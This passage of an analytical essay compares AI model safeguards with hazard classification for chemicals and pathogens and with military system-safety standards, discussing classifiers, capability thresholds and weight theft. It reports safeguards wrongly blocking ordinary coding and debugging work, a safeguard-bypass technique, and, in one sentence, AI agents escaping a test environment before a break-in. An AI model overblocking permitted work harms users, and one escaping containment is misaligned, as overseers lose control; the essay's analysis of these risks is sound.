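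It also works only for slow attacks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is hard to make where a few requests can cause serious harm, and they leave such fast harms as an open problem. A month's delay in responding might be acceptable when a novice is trying to grow a pathogen, but it would be far too long when a criminal needs one working exploit. No response would have been fast enough for the question about the busy building, which took only one answer. The safety case also covers only novices, so the developer has to show separately that the model couldn't add much to the risk from anyone else, including skilled teams.

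### Wrongful refusals and computing costs

A reactor safety function that acted all the time would never miss a demand, but the reactor would never produce anything. Developers face the same trade-off when they decide how readily a classifier should block requests. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that Anthropic deliberately set a wide safety margin, accepting that Fable 5's safeguards would block some harmless requests in order to let fewer risky ones through. The classifier that Anthropic added in June blocks legitimate coding and debugging requests more often than before.

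The effect on users may have been large. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that BridgeMind, which runs coding tests, repeated them after the model returned. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9, and its score for reorganising code from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind attributed the drops to safeguards that sent ordinary tasks to the older model. Nobody has independently verified these results, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect, although Anthropic had itself warned of more wrongful blocks.

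Even an accurate classifier can block mostly harmless requests, because harmful ones are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless. A developer may well accept this for help with pathogens, but for debugging it would annoy many programmers, and some would move to a company with weaker safeguards, much as a factory worker removes a guard that slows him down.

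Safeguards also use computing power, most of it on harmless requests. In the design by Clymer and colleagues, one classifier checks every request from every user, and a second checks each request together with its answer.

Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing unit, evaluated both the original and the new safeguards, so the government's review covered more than Anthropic's own numbers. Anthropic also said that when the Amazon technique still works, the answers contain only public information or give an attacker no meaningful help. That would be reassuring about this technique, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail against techniques that nobody has reported, which is the figure a PFD for the whole model would need.

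### Published and stolen weights

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. Once someone with a copy of the weights has removed the safeguards, the PFD is permanently 1. Davies says that models with published weights are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The National reports that all 13 modified copies without safeguards failed in the Tech Against Terrorism survey.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues therefore depends on a claim that the safeguards will stay in place. They support this claim with the developer's commitments and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This argument may be reasonable for a model that mainly helps novices, but it would be harder to defend for one that finds flaws in widely used software, since a hostile government has both a reason to steal the model and people who know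 how.

Competitors may also publish an equally capable model. In July 2026, AISI reported that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. So good safeguards on the best closed models may delay misuse by only a few months. AISI still considers the delay valuable, because defenders can use it to prepare.

An engineer who couldn't rely on the vents would keep less reactant in the reactor. The nearest equivalent for a model is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the capability never develops. AISI tested this in October 2026 on open models that work with proteins. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable, because further training may restore what the developer left out.

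## Classifying chemicals and biological agents by their intrinsic properties

When chemists and microbiologists classify hazards, they have long started with the properties of the substance or organism and considered accidents and misuse afterwards. A developer who leaves dangerous material out of the training data is treating a model's abilities in a similar way, as dangerous whether or not anything goes wrong. Anthropic borrowed from this tradition when it designed its AI Safety Levels.

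### Acute toxicity and the LD50

The Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) is a set of criteria that countries can adopt so that a drum of solvent carries the same warning everywhere. A sub-committee of the United Nations (2024) maintains it. One of its hazard classes is acute toxicity, which for swallowed substances means harm from a single dose or several doses within 24 hours. The main measure is the LD50, the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight that kills half of a group of test animals. A lower LD50 means a stronger poison.

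| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Warning on the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | Above 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Above 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Above 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Above 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

The first four limits come from UNECE (2009), the UN commission that provides the sub-committee's secretariat. Certifico, which reproduces a later text, gives the range for Category 5. Countries can leave categories out, and the European Union's version, in *Acute toxicity*, has only Categories 1 to 4.

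An often-quoted LD50 for caffeine in rats is 192 mg/kg, which puts pure caffeine in Category 3. Results vary between laboratories, and some have been above 300 mg/kg, which would put it in Category 4. If people were as sensitive as the rats in the first experiment, 13 grams each would kill about half of a group of 70 kg adults. That is a few spoonfuls of the powder, or the amount in about 130 cups of coffee.

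Toxicologists can often classify a mixture without testing it. If ingredient $i$ makes up $C_i$ per cent of the mixture and has an acute toxicity estimate (usually its LD50) of $ATE_i$, then

$$\frac{100}{ATE_{mix}} = \sum_i \frac{C_i}{ATE_i}$$

A syrup that is 10% caffeine and otherwise harmless has an estimate of 1,920 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 4.

Laboratories no longer have to find the exact LD50 either. In the acute toxic class method, they give a fixed dose to a few animals and use the number of deaths to decide whether to stop or to try a higher or lower dose. According to enfo.hu, the method is reproducible and ranks substances much as other tests do, and researchers have checked it extensively against published LD50 values.

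### Hazard-based and risk-based regulation

Caffeine is in the same hazard category in a sealed drum as in an open bowl on a kitchen table. The risk differs because it also depends on how likely somebody is to swallow the caffeine, and how much. Regulators disagree about whether to restrict a substance because of its category alone.

Under hazard-based regulation, a substance's intrinsic properties sometimes determine whether it is allowed. The EU's 2009 pesticide law, for example, generally bars ingredients known or presumed to cause cancer in people, unless exposure is negligible. Under risk-based regulation, regulators estimate how much of the substance people will absorb and allow uses whose expected harm is low enough.

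Critics of the hazard-based approach say that it can lead regulators to ban a useful product that hardly anyone absorbs, and that farmers may replace it with something worse. A hazard category can also hide large differences in potency. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat in the same group as tobacco smoking and asbestos, because it groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, not by how much cancer they cause.

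Defenders of the approach reply that exposure estimates depend on assumptions about behaviour, for example that farmers wear gloves and follow the label. The worker who takes the guard off his press is a reason to doubt them. Estimates can also take years, and a chemical that persists in soil and water can't be recalled if the estimate proves wrong.

Each approach seems right for some cases. A ban based on intrinsic properties is easiest to defend when the harm is severe and irreversible and nobody can predict or control exposure. It makes little sense when experts control every dose, as in chemotherapy. Some chemotherapy drugs can cause cancer, but doctors are right to give them to patients who would otherwise die.

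### Risk groups and biosafety levels

Microbiologists sort pathogens into four risk groups and laboratories into four biosafety levels. The risk groups in this table follow the criteria of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), as given in Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. The last column lists typical precautions.

| | Risk group: the agent | Biosafety level: the laboratory |
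|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not associated with disease in healthy adults | Open benches and hand washing |
| 2 | Disease that is rarely serious and often preventable or treatable | Restricted access, and ventilated cabinets for work that may release droplets |
| 3 | Serious or lethal disease that may be preventable or treatable | Air that flows inwards, and cabinets for all open work with the agent |
| 4 | Serious or lethal disease that usually can't be prevented or treated | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

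Risk groups are less intrinsic than LD50 categories because they depend partly on the medicine available. A new vaccine could move a virus from group 4 to group 3 even if the virus itself did not change. Risk groups also depend on who might be harmed. The University of Alabama at Birmingham's *Risk Group Classification* (2018) lists NIH's criteria alongside those of the World Health Organization (WHO), which put a microbe in group 1 only if it is unlikely to cause disease in people or animals.

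The biosafety level depends on the work as well as the agent. HIV is in Risk Group 3, but hospital laboratories usually test patients' blood for it at level 2, because they don't grow the virus. Conversely, NIH (2013) advised laboratories to consider level 3 practices when they work with high concentrations of some Risk Group 2 agents. An NIH committee agreed in 1995 that the risk group is only NIH's initial guidance for choosing the containment level.

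Because risk groups and biosafety levels have matching numbers, it is easy to forget that an agent's risk group doesn't by itself determine a laboratory's biosafety level. According to the foreword of WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), the earlier classifications led people to think the two correspond directly, so WHO stopped using both scales. Laboratories that follow the new manual assess the agent together with the procedure, the equipment and the competence of the staff. They always apply a set of core requirements, add heightened control measures if the risk is still too high, and use maximum containment for the most dangerous work.

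WHO gives the example of a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The amount they come into contact with also matters. The biological counterpart of the LD50 is the ID50, the number of organisms that infects half of the people exposed. In a simple model where each organism has the same independent chance of starting an infection, the chance that a dose $D$ infects someone is

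$$P = 1 - 2^{-D/ID_{50}}$$

Suppose the ID50 is 100 organisms. A technician who breathes in 10 of them while moving liquid between tubes has about a 7% chance of infection. If a tube bursts in a centrifuge and she breathes in 1,000, infection is almost certain. The pathogen and its risk group are the same in both cases.

WHO also cites a review of recent laboratory infections, most of which were caused by human factors rather than malfunctioning engineering controls. Staff had pricked themselves with needles, worn the wrong protective equipment or worked without adequate training. Checking only for broken cabinets and fans would therefore have missed most of the causes.

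Assessing each case takes expertise, and a small clinic may be safer following a table. The United States still uses both scales, but NIH is reconsidering the risk groups. It proposed a new biosafety policy in August 2026, and in its *Request for Comment* (2026) it asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point, especially for genetically modified agents. Those agents are a known weakness of the risk groups, since NIH's list of agents (2019) leaves out mutated and recombined strains. The current guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, and the draft policy would also cover natural pathogens, according to NIH's table of changes (2026). The comment period ended on 19 October.

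### Select agents and dual-use research

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure and release, while biosecurity means preventing theft and misuse. For biosecurity, US law relies on a list of pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can possess a listed agent, and people who handle these agents must pass a security check. Congress and the agencies chose the agents mainly for the damage they could do, so even a laboratory with a perfect safety record must register.

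Dual-use research is legitimate work whose results could also help someone cause harm, such as an experiment that shows how a bird virus could spread between mammals. A 2012 US policy covered 15 listed agents and seven kinds of experiment. The government then wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* reports that on 5 May the White House ordered officials to revise or replace the broader policy within 120 days.

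The replacement took more than a year. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July, according to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The policy replaces the earlier dual-use policies but leaves the select agent rules in force.

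The new policy has no list of agents. It prohibits federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. If an outcome is possible but less likely, an independent body must review the project first. Researchers can ignore outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely.

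Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised such experiments, welcomes the provision for uncertain cases and argues in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that no number of lists can cover everything biologists might do. But a researcher can look up her virus on a list and get an answer. The Congressional Research Service described the old categories as separately overseen, and the new definition combines them under one broad test. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear. Much will depend on the agencies' guidance, which the policy requires by mid-November 2026. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. An earlier suspension of federal funding for such research continues until the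 new system is in place.

The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government considers a concern. A scientist may therefore use an AI model to design a more transmissible virus, but the policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. The U.S. Government has also promised to set up a group to monitor developments that involve both biology and AI.

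Companies that make DNA to order face a similar change. From 13 October 2026, they must look for sequences whose function makes them dangerous, even if the sequences don't resemble anything on a government list, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026). Guidance on how to do this had not appeared by 2 October.

### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, instead counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit that purpose. Under this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, chlorine is legal when held for treating water but is a chemical weapon when loaded into a shell.

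The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with very few peaceful uses, such as sarin. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Chlorine isn't on any of the lists, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. The lists make inspection practical, but the ban also covers chemicals that nobody anticipated.

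An AI rule could combine purpose and lists in the same way, by prohibiting the use of any model to plan an attack and requiring extra checks for models with certain abilities. Determining a user's purpose would be difficult. An inspector can ask why a small paint company needs 50 tonnes of a nerve agent precursor, but a single question to a model about when a building is busy gives no clue to the user's purpose. A long series of questions about growing a pathogen might, so the pattern of a customer's requests is probably the closest equivalent to the quantity of a chemical.

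### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic said it had modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on the US biosafety levels. Each ASL covered both a degree of dangerous capability and the safeguards it required, whereas microbiologists use separate scales for danger and precautions.

Anthropic later separated capability thresholds from safeguards too. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the thresholds, which resemble risk groups, determine when a model needs the ASL Standards. These standards are sets of safeguards, similar to biosafety levels.

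Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) reports that the thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models had clearly come close to some of them, but it couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. Slower studies were also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards when it was in doubt.

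If one experiment puts caffeine's LD50 at 192 mg/kg and another puts it above 300, a toxicologist may be unsure of the category, but she usually knows what she is measuring and how to measure it again. In AI, the closest equivalent to an LD50 is uplift, because it also concerns harm and not just knowledge. But measuring uplift requires trials with people, and even the trial with 153 novices left a wide range of possible effects. Benchmark scores are easier to obtain, but using them is more like inferring a chemical's toxicity from its structure.

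| | Toxic chemical | Pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stable property** | The molecule stays the same | It can mutate | The weights stay the same, but measured ability depends on prompts and tools |
| **Standard test** | Validated animal tests | Shared criteria and expert judgement | Companies largely choose their own tests |
| **Dose** | Milligrams per kilogram | Number of organisms | No agreed unit |
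| **Containment** | Closed vessels and protective clothing | Cabinets, airflow and suits | Isolation before release, then safeguards and access checks |
| **Copying** | Someone has to manufacture more | It multiplies in a suitable host or culture | Anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost |

Strictly, a model is more stable than a virus, since its weights don't change unless somebody changes them. What changes is how much of its ability a tester manages to draw out. Suppose a model answers a laboratory question correctly 20% of the time. If the tester asks ten times and keeps the best answer, the success rate rises to

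$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

provided that the attempts are independent and the tester can recognise a correct answer. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its evaluations under the first policy lacked basic techniques such as this one, or such as having the model reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, but two companies could still put the same model in different classes because one of them tested it better.

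A low score may therefore mean only that the testing was weak. Toxicologists have a milder version of this problem, because a test detects only the kind of harm it was designed to measure. Thalidomide hardly ever killed laboratory rodents, even at very high doses, but it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children whose mothers took it while pregnant. So the GHS has separate classes for cancer, damage to reproduction and other harms. A model with a low score in biology may likewise be very good at breaking into computers.

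AI models have no equivalent of a dose, and this is harder to fix than the lack of a standard test. Halving the amount of caffeine makes it less dangerous, and the mixture formula gives a rough estimate of how much. The number of requests a user makes is not a comparable measure, because one answer might be enough for an attacker, while a thousand answers on the same subject might not help a novice. No similar formula predicts the capability of a model combined with a search engine and a program that runs code, so testers have to try the combination. Another difference is that caffeine poisons the person who swallows it, while the answers a weapons builder gets endanger other people.

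Containment works for pathogens because a laboratory can study a virus without exposing the public, whereas a company earns money from a model by letting millions of people use it. Biosafety levels therefore fit best before release, when a developer tries to keep its AI agents inside a test environment, as OpenAI failed to do before the break-in at Hugging Face. Biosafety levels are meant to prevent accidents, so the select agent rules, which control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, fit misuse better. OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers is a similar control on access.

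Copying weakens both kinds of control. A thief who steals a toxin has only the amount he took, and one who steals a virus must keep it alive and know how to grow it. A thief who copies a model's weights still needs suitable computers, but the copy works as well as the original, and the developer may not notice the theft. The thief can also train the copy further, and the developer's test results may then no longer apply, just as NIH's list doesn't apply to mutated strains.

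### What a capability class can justify

A class can justify precautions before anyone has estimated the probability of harm. St. Norbert College, a small college in Wisconsin, doesn't allow agents that need biosafety level 3 or 4 on its campus. It doesn't have to calculate the chance of an escape first, and it loses little because it can teach biology without them. An AI developer can similarly require a classifier, protection against theft and longer testing for every model above a certain capability. Classification also helps a government with few testers decide which models to examine first.

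A model's class doesn't measure the probability of harm. Two models may be equally able to help a weapons builder, but if one is available to 50 vetted laboratories and the other to anybody with an internet connection, the builder is much more likely to get the second. A class also doesn't show whether the safeguards attached to it are good enough, just as a Category 3 label on a chemical doesn't show whether the warehouse storing it is locked. And because a low score may only reflect weak testing, a low class doesn't justify removing protections that are easy to keep.

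How strictly a regulator should treat a model because of its hazard class depends partly on how the developer releases it. A ban based on capability alone would often be excessive for a model that the company runs itself, because the company still controls exposure. Publishing the weights gives up that control permanently. Hazard-based regulation of chemicals is easiest to defend when exposure can't be controlled, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to allow publication of a model that would greatly help people make weapons, even without an estimate of how many would try.

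## System safety for munitions, which are built to do harm

An artillery shell is meant to explode over an enemy position and kill, and it has failed if it lands without exploding. Engineers still assess the safety of shells, so munitions are an obvious place to look for a way to analyse AI models that are dangerous because they work.

American engineers follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E. It covers trucks and radios as well as weapons, from design to disposal.

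### Planned and unplanned deaths

MIL-STD-882E defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an "unplanned event" that kills or injures someone, causes occupational illness, or damages property or the environment. A mishap is an event that results in such harm, including "unintentional death".

If a shell explodes in a storehouse and kills a worker, that is a mishap. If the same explosive kills the soldier the gunners were aiming at, there is no mishap, because they planned and intended his death. The shell's ability to kill him also isn't a hazard as the standard defines it, and an analyst has no risk to assess.

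Rodriguez (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, a presentation on the new definitions, says that "unplanned" was added to emphasise that mishaps typically aren't planned. The same list of definitions defines safety without that word, as freedom from conditions that can cause death or injury. Taken literally, this means no working shell could be safe. This causes little trouble in practice, because engineers work from the definitions of hazard and mishap.

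As an exception, a mishap also includes harm to the environment from planned events. When soldiers practise on a firing range, their shells may leave metals and explosive residue in the soil, and this pollution counts as a mishap even though it was expected. According to Rodriguez, the exception lets environmental specialists use the same method. It fits awkwardly with the definition of a hazard, which still requires an unplanned event. But it shows that engineers can apply the method to planned harm, although the Department of Defense chose not to apply it to planned harm to people in the target area.

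The safety engineer's job is only to make sure that the weapon does harm when and where its owners have decided it should. This is less callous than it sounds, because other people deal with intended harm. Commanders choose targets, and lawyers check them against the law of war. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) describes how engineers support this work with lists of places that forces must not strike and simulations of the damage to people and buildings nearby.

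### A round that explodes in storage

The propellant in an artillery round breaks down slowly, and heat speeds this up. In a hot storehouse, the propellant can eventually catch fire by itself and set off the shell. This can happen even if nobody has made a mistake and every round meets its specification.

Under MIL-STD-882E, the engineers record this in a hazard tracking system, a log of each hazard, the mishaps it could cause, the measures against it and the people who accepted the risk. They then put the worst plausible result into one of four severity categories. (The standard also has criteria for environmental damage.)

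| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | \$10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | \$1 million to \$10 million |
| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | \$100,000 to \$1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Less than \$100,000 |

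An explosion could kill a worker, so the severity is Catastrophic. The engineers next choose a probability level, using failure data if they have any and verbal descriptions if they don't. A matrix then gives the risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
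| C. Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| E. Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Suppose that each round has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding during its storage. For a single round, an explosion is Remote ("unlikely, but possible"), and the risk is Serious. But if the army stores 500,000 rounds, it should expect about five explosions. That makes an explosion Occasional for the whole stock ("will occur several times"), and the risk is High. Programmes have to document the numerical definitions of probability they use, so a reader can at least see whether the engineers rated one round or the whole stock. An AI developer would have a similar choice between rating one conversation and rating the hundreds of millions that its users have.

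### Reducing the risk and accepting the rest

The standard ranks measures from most to least effective. The language-model equivalents in the last column are rough, and engineers could disagree about where refusal training belongs.

| Measure | Artillery round | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Use a propellant that cannot ignite by itself | Leave dangerous material out of the training data |
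| Change the design | Use a more stable propellant | Train the model to refuse |
| Add a protective feature | Put each round in a container that stops a fire from spreading | Add a classifier that blocks requests |
| Add a warning device | Fit a temperature alarm | Alert staff to suspicious accounts |
| Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Write a limit on storage time | Forbid weapons work in the terms of service |

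Engineers should avoid relying only on the last kind of measure for hazards that could kill someone. A developer whose only protection against weapons builders was its terms of service would therefore go against the standard's advice.

Engineers can eliminate self-ignition from a round, but removing the explosive would make the round useless. The standard allows for this by defining system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the limits of operational effectiveness, time and cost. An explosive that could kill someone by accident stays at Medium risk or above, however unlikely the accident. Only eliminating the hazard removes it from the matrix, and training and protective equipment don't count as elimination.

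Somebody with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. According to Rodriguez, a programme manager accepts Low and Medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts Serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the service or agency accepts High ones. A representative of the users must also agree to Serious and High risks. At one test centre, the commander must approve High risks and staff review them every year, according to an Air Force supplement from May 2026. The centre's own matrix uses "Medium" for the level that is "Serious" in MIL-STD-882E, so an official who moved there could easily misread a report.

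An earlier version of the standard used the term "residual mishap risk" for what remained after all the measures were in place. Rodriguez explains that the 2012 edition dropped it because the term required acceptance at only one point and encouraged engineers to declare a hazard closed and stop looking for improvements. Since 2007, officials have had to accept a known risk before anyone or anything is exposed to it, including people at a test.

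*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E gives little guidance on which measures suit each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. That may work well for a military truck, but ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so it would be less useful for hazards such as the normal aging of a round's propellant.

### Where the matrix runs out

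The highest severity category, Catastrophic, covers everything from one death or a loss of \$10 million upward. The standard also generally groups all probabilities below one in a million together as Improbable.

Suppose two accidents each have a probability of 1 in 2 million. One would kill a single storehouse worker, and the other 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.0000005 for the first and 0.05 for the second, but both have the code 1E and a Medium risk. Under Rodriguez's list, a programme manager could accept either. Making the second accident a thousand times less likely wouldn't change its code.

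A programme can use different tables if it gets formal approval and derives them from the standard ones. An AI developer could therefore add categories that begin at, say, 100, 10,000 and 1 million deaths. Without these categories, the matrix would be of little use for the risks that capability thresholds are meant to address, because almost all of them would start in the same column.

### Fuzes and insensitive munitions

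A fuze sets off a weapon's main explosive, and it can do so only after it arms. *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024) recounts that fuzes in the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and that weapons often exploded unintentionally. During the Second World War, designers began to require two independent physical conditions before a fuze could arm.

Modern American fuzes must have at least two safety features, each able on its own to prevent unintended arming. The features have to respond to different physical conditions, preferably ones the fuze won't meet before launch. In an artillery shell, one feature might unlock under the acceleration of firing and the other under the shell's spin. A shell that falls off a truck hits the ground hard but doesn't spin thousands of times a minute, so the second feature would stay locked.

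*MIL-STD-1316E* requires safety systems to let no more than one fuze in a million arm or function before someone deliberately starts the arming sequence. To demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 million trials without a failure, so the standard accepts a combination of tests and analysis. The US military's *Fuze Design, Safety Criteria for* (2017) replaced *MIL-STD-1316E* and is the current version.

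The fuze also has to work when gunners fire the shell, and every safety feature is one more part that can stop it from working. If each of $n$ independent features unlocks wrongly with probability $p$ and stays locked wrongly with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{arms too soon}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{dud}) = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $q = 0.005$, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

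| Safety features | Arms too soon | Fails to arm when fired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1.5% |

Designers accept a second safety feature because it makes premature arming a thousand times less likely and only doubles the number of duds. It helps much less if the two features share a weakness, as AI safeguards often do. Duds are also dangerous, since farmers and children find them years later. *MIL-STD-1316E* therefore requires an electrically fired fuze to drain its firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or reaching the end of its arming life, and to have features that help disposal teams make it safe.

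A fuze can't prevent every accident, because a fire or a bullet may set off the main explosive directly. In July 1967, a stray electrical signal fired a rocket across the deck of the American aircraft carrier *Forrestal*. The rocket hit a parked aircraft and started a fuel fire, which set off the first bomb about a minute and a half later. The disaster killed 134 sailors.

Accidents of this kind led to insensitive munitions, which are much harder to set off by accident but do about as much damage when fired. Testers burn them, heat them slowly, shoot at them and explode another munition beside them. In most of these tests, the munition may burn but must not explode. MIL-STD-882E lists insensitive-munitions rules among the requirements that a programme must identify at the start. The tests include hits by bullets and fragments, which usually come from an enemy who wants the munition to explode,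 but the explosion would still be a mishap because the munition's owner didn't intend it.

### Nuclear weapons

In a nuclear weapon, conventional explosives squeeze a core of plutonium or uranium. The explosives normally have to go off at several points almost simultaneously to compress the core evenly. In an accident, they are more likely to go off at one point, such as where a bullet hits.

A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if a detonation at any single point in its explosive has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than that of 4 pounds (1.8 kg) of TNT. The criterion doesn't depend on how often such accidents happen, because the analyst assumes the accident has happened and asks what follows, as with a car's malfunctions under ISO 26262. Designers meet the criterion mainly through the physics of the weapon, so a broken switch or a careless guard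 can't undo that protection.

Two accidents tested the principle. In 1966, an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and in 1968 another crashed near Thule in Greenland. Conventional explosives went off in some of the bombs at Palomares and in all four at Thule. Both accidents scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion.

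Since 1968, separate American criteria have limited the chance that faulty components detonate a weapon before anyone has sent the signals to use it. The limit is one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident, such as a crash or a fire. For a stockpile of 4,000 weapons, the first limit adds up to a chance of 4 in a million. Engineers applying these criteria calculate with probabilities far below the level where MIL-STD-882E's matrix stops.

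Governments want a nuclear weapon to work always when they authorise its use and never otherwise, and those numbers cover only half of that. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, as in a fuze. One later design combined strong links, which stay open until they receive a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to imitate, with weak links, which fail first in a fire. The weapon therefore loses the ability to detonate before heat can damage a strong link. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that lost its dangerous abilities when somebody trained away its refusals, but nobody seems to have a dependable way to build one.

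### Locks against unauthorised use

None of these features would stop a soldier determined to start a war. In the early 1960s, the United States kept many nuclear weapons at bases of its European allies, sometimes with only a few American guards. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons, now known as permissive action links. A locked weapon can't detonate until someone enters a code, which its guards don't have.

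Later versions accept only a few wrong codes before they disable the weapon. If the code has six digits and a thief can try ten, his chance of guessing it is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Limiting the number of tries works better here than against jailbreaks, because the thief learns almost nothing about the right code from entering a wrong one.

These locks made preventing deliberate misuse part of weapon design. Designers have to prevent harm even when the weapon works and the person using it intends the harm. The American safety standards for nuclear weapon systems call for positive measures to prevent both inadvertent launch and deliberate launch without valid orders. The criteria for accidents include figures such as one in a billion, but the standard for deliberate launch is stated only in words. Engineers can calculate how likely a guess is to succeed, but they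 have no such calculation for whether a guard will turn traitor.

MIL-STD-882E doesn't specify whose plans and intentions count. A thief who sets off a stolen bomb intends the deaths, but the bomb's owner doesn't. If the thief's intention counted, the analysis would leave out the theft along with authorised attacks, which would be absurd for a nuclear weapon. A more sensible reading of "unplanned" is "unplanned by the owner". This is consistent with the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which, as DeLuca and Vega summarise it, requires standards that reduce the risks of unintended attacks and of interference by unauthorised people.

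### Civilian deaths and later revisions

Civilians near a target are a harder case, because a commander may foresee their deaths without intending them. On 27 September 2023, the Department of Defense issued Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, partly to address this problem. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), the change defines civilian harm and requires programmes to identify requirements for reducing it.

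The plan behind the change asked safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch and adjusting the power of the explosion. An abort could save a bus that drives into the path of a missile that is working perfectly, so it is close to a safeguard against harm from competence. But the changes that Hales lists don't alter the definitions of hazard and mishap, so the analysis addresses civilian harm through a requirement for certain features and still excludes harm to enemy soldiers.

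Progress on the wider plan has since stalled. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal year 2025 (DoD OIG, 2026). The department's components had also stopped funding a data system and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

No newer revision of the standard seems to have appeared. A catalogue lists the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), the text with Change 1, as the latest version, and the Air Force supplement from May 2026 still cites it. Hales reports that a working group considered 31 outside standards as replacements. It rejected the only serious candidate, partly because that standard didn't require anyone to approve a risk before people were exposed to it. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the group then identified 62 gaps in the existing standard. Revision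 F, and later G, would follow only if officials approved them.

Civilian standards bodies are working on the same subject. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63187-1 Systems engineering* (2025) is a draft standard for complex defence systems. The Pentagon's research office, OUSD(R&E), acknowledges in *System Safety Engineering* that AI and autonomy require system safety to develop further.

### Using MIL-STD-882E for AI models

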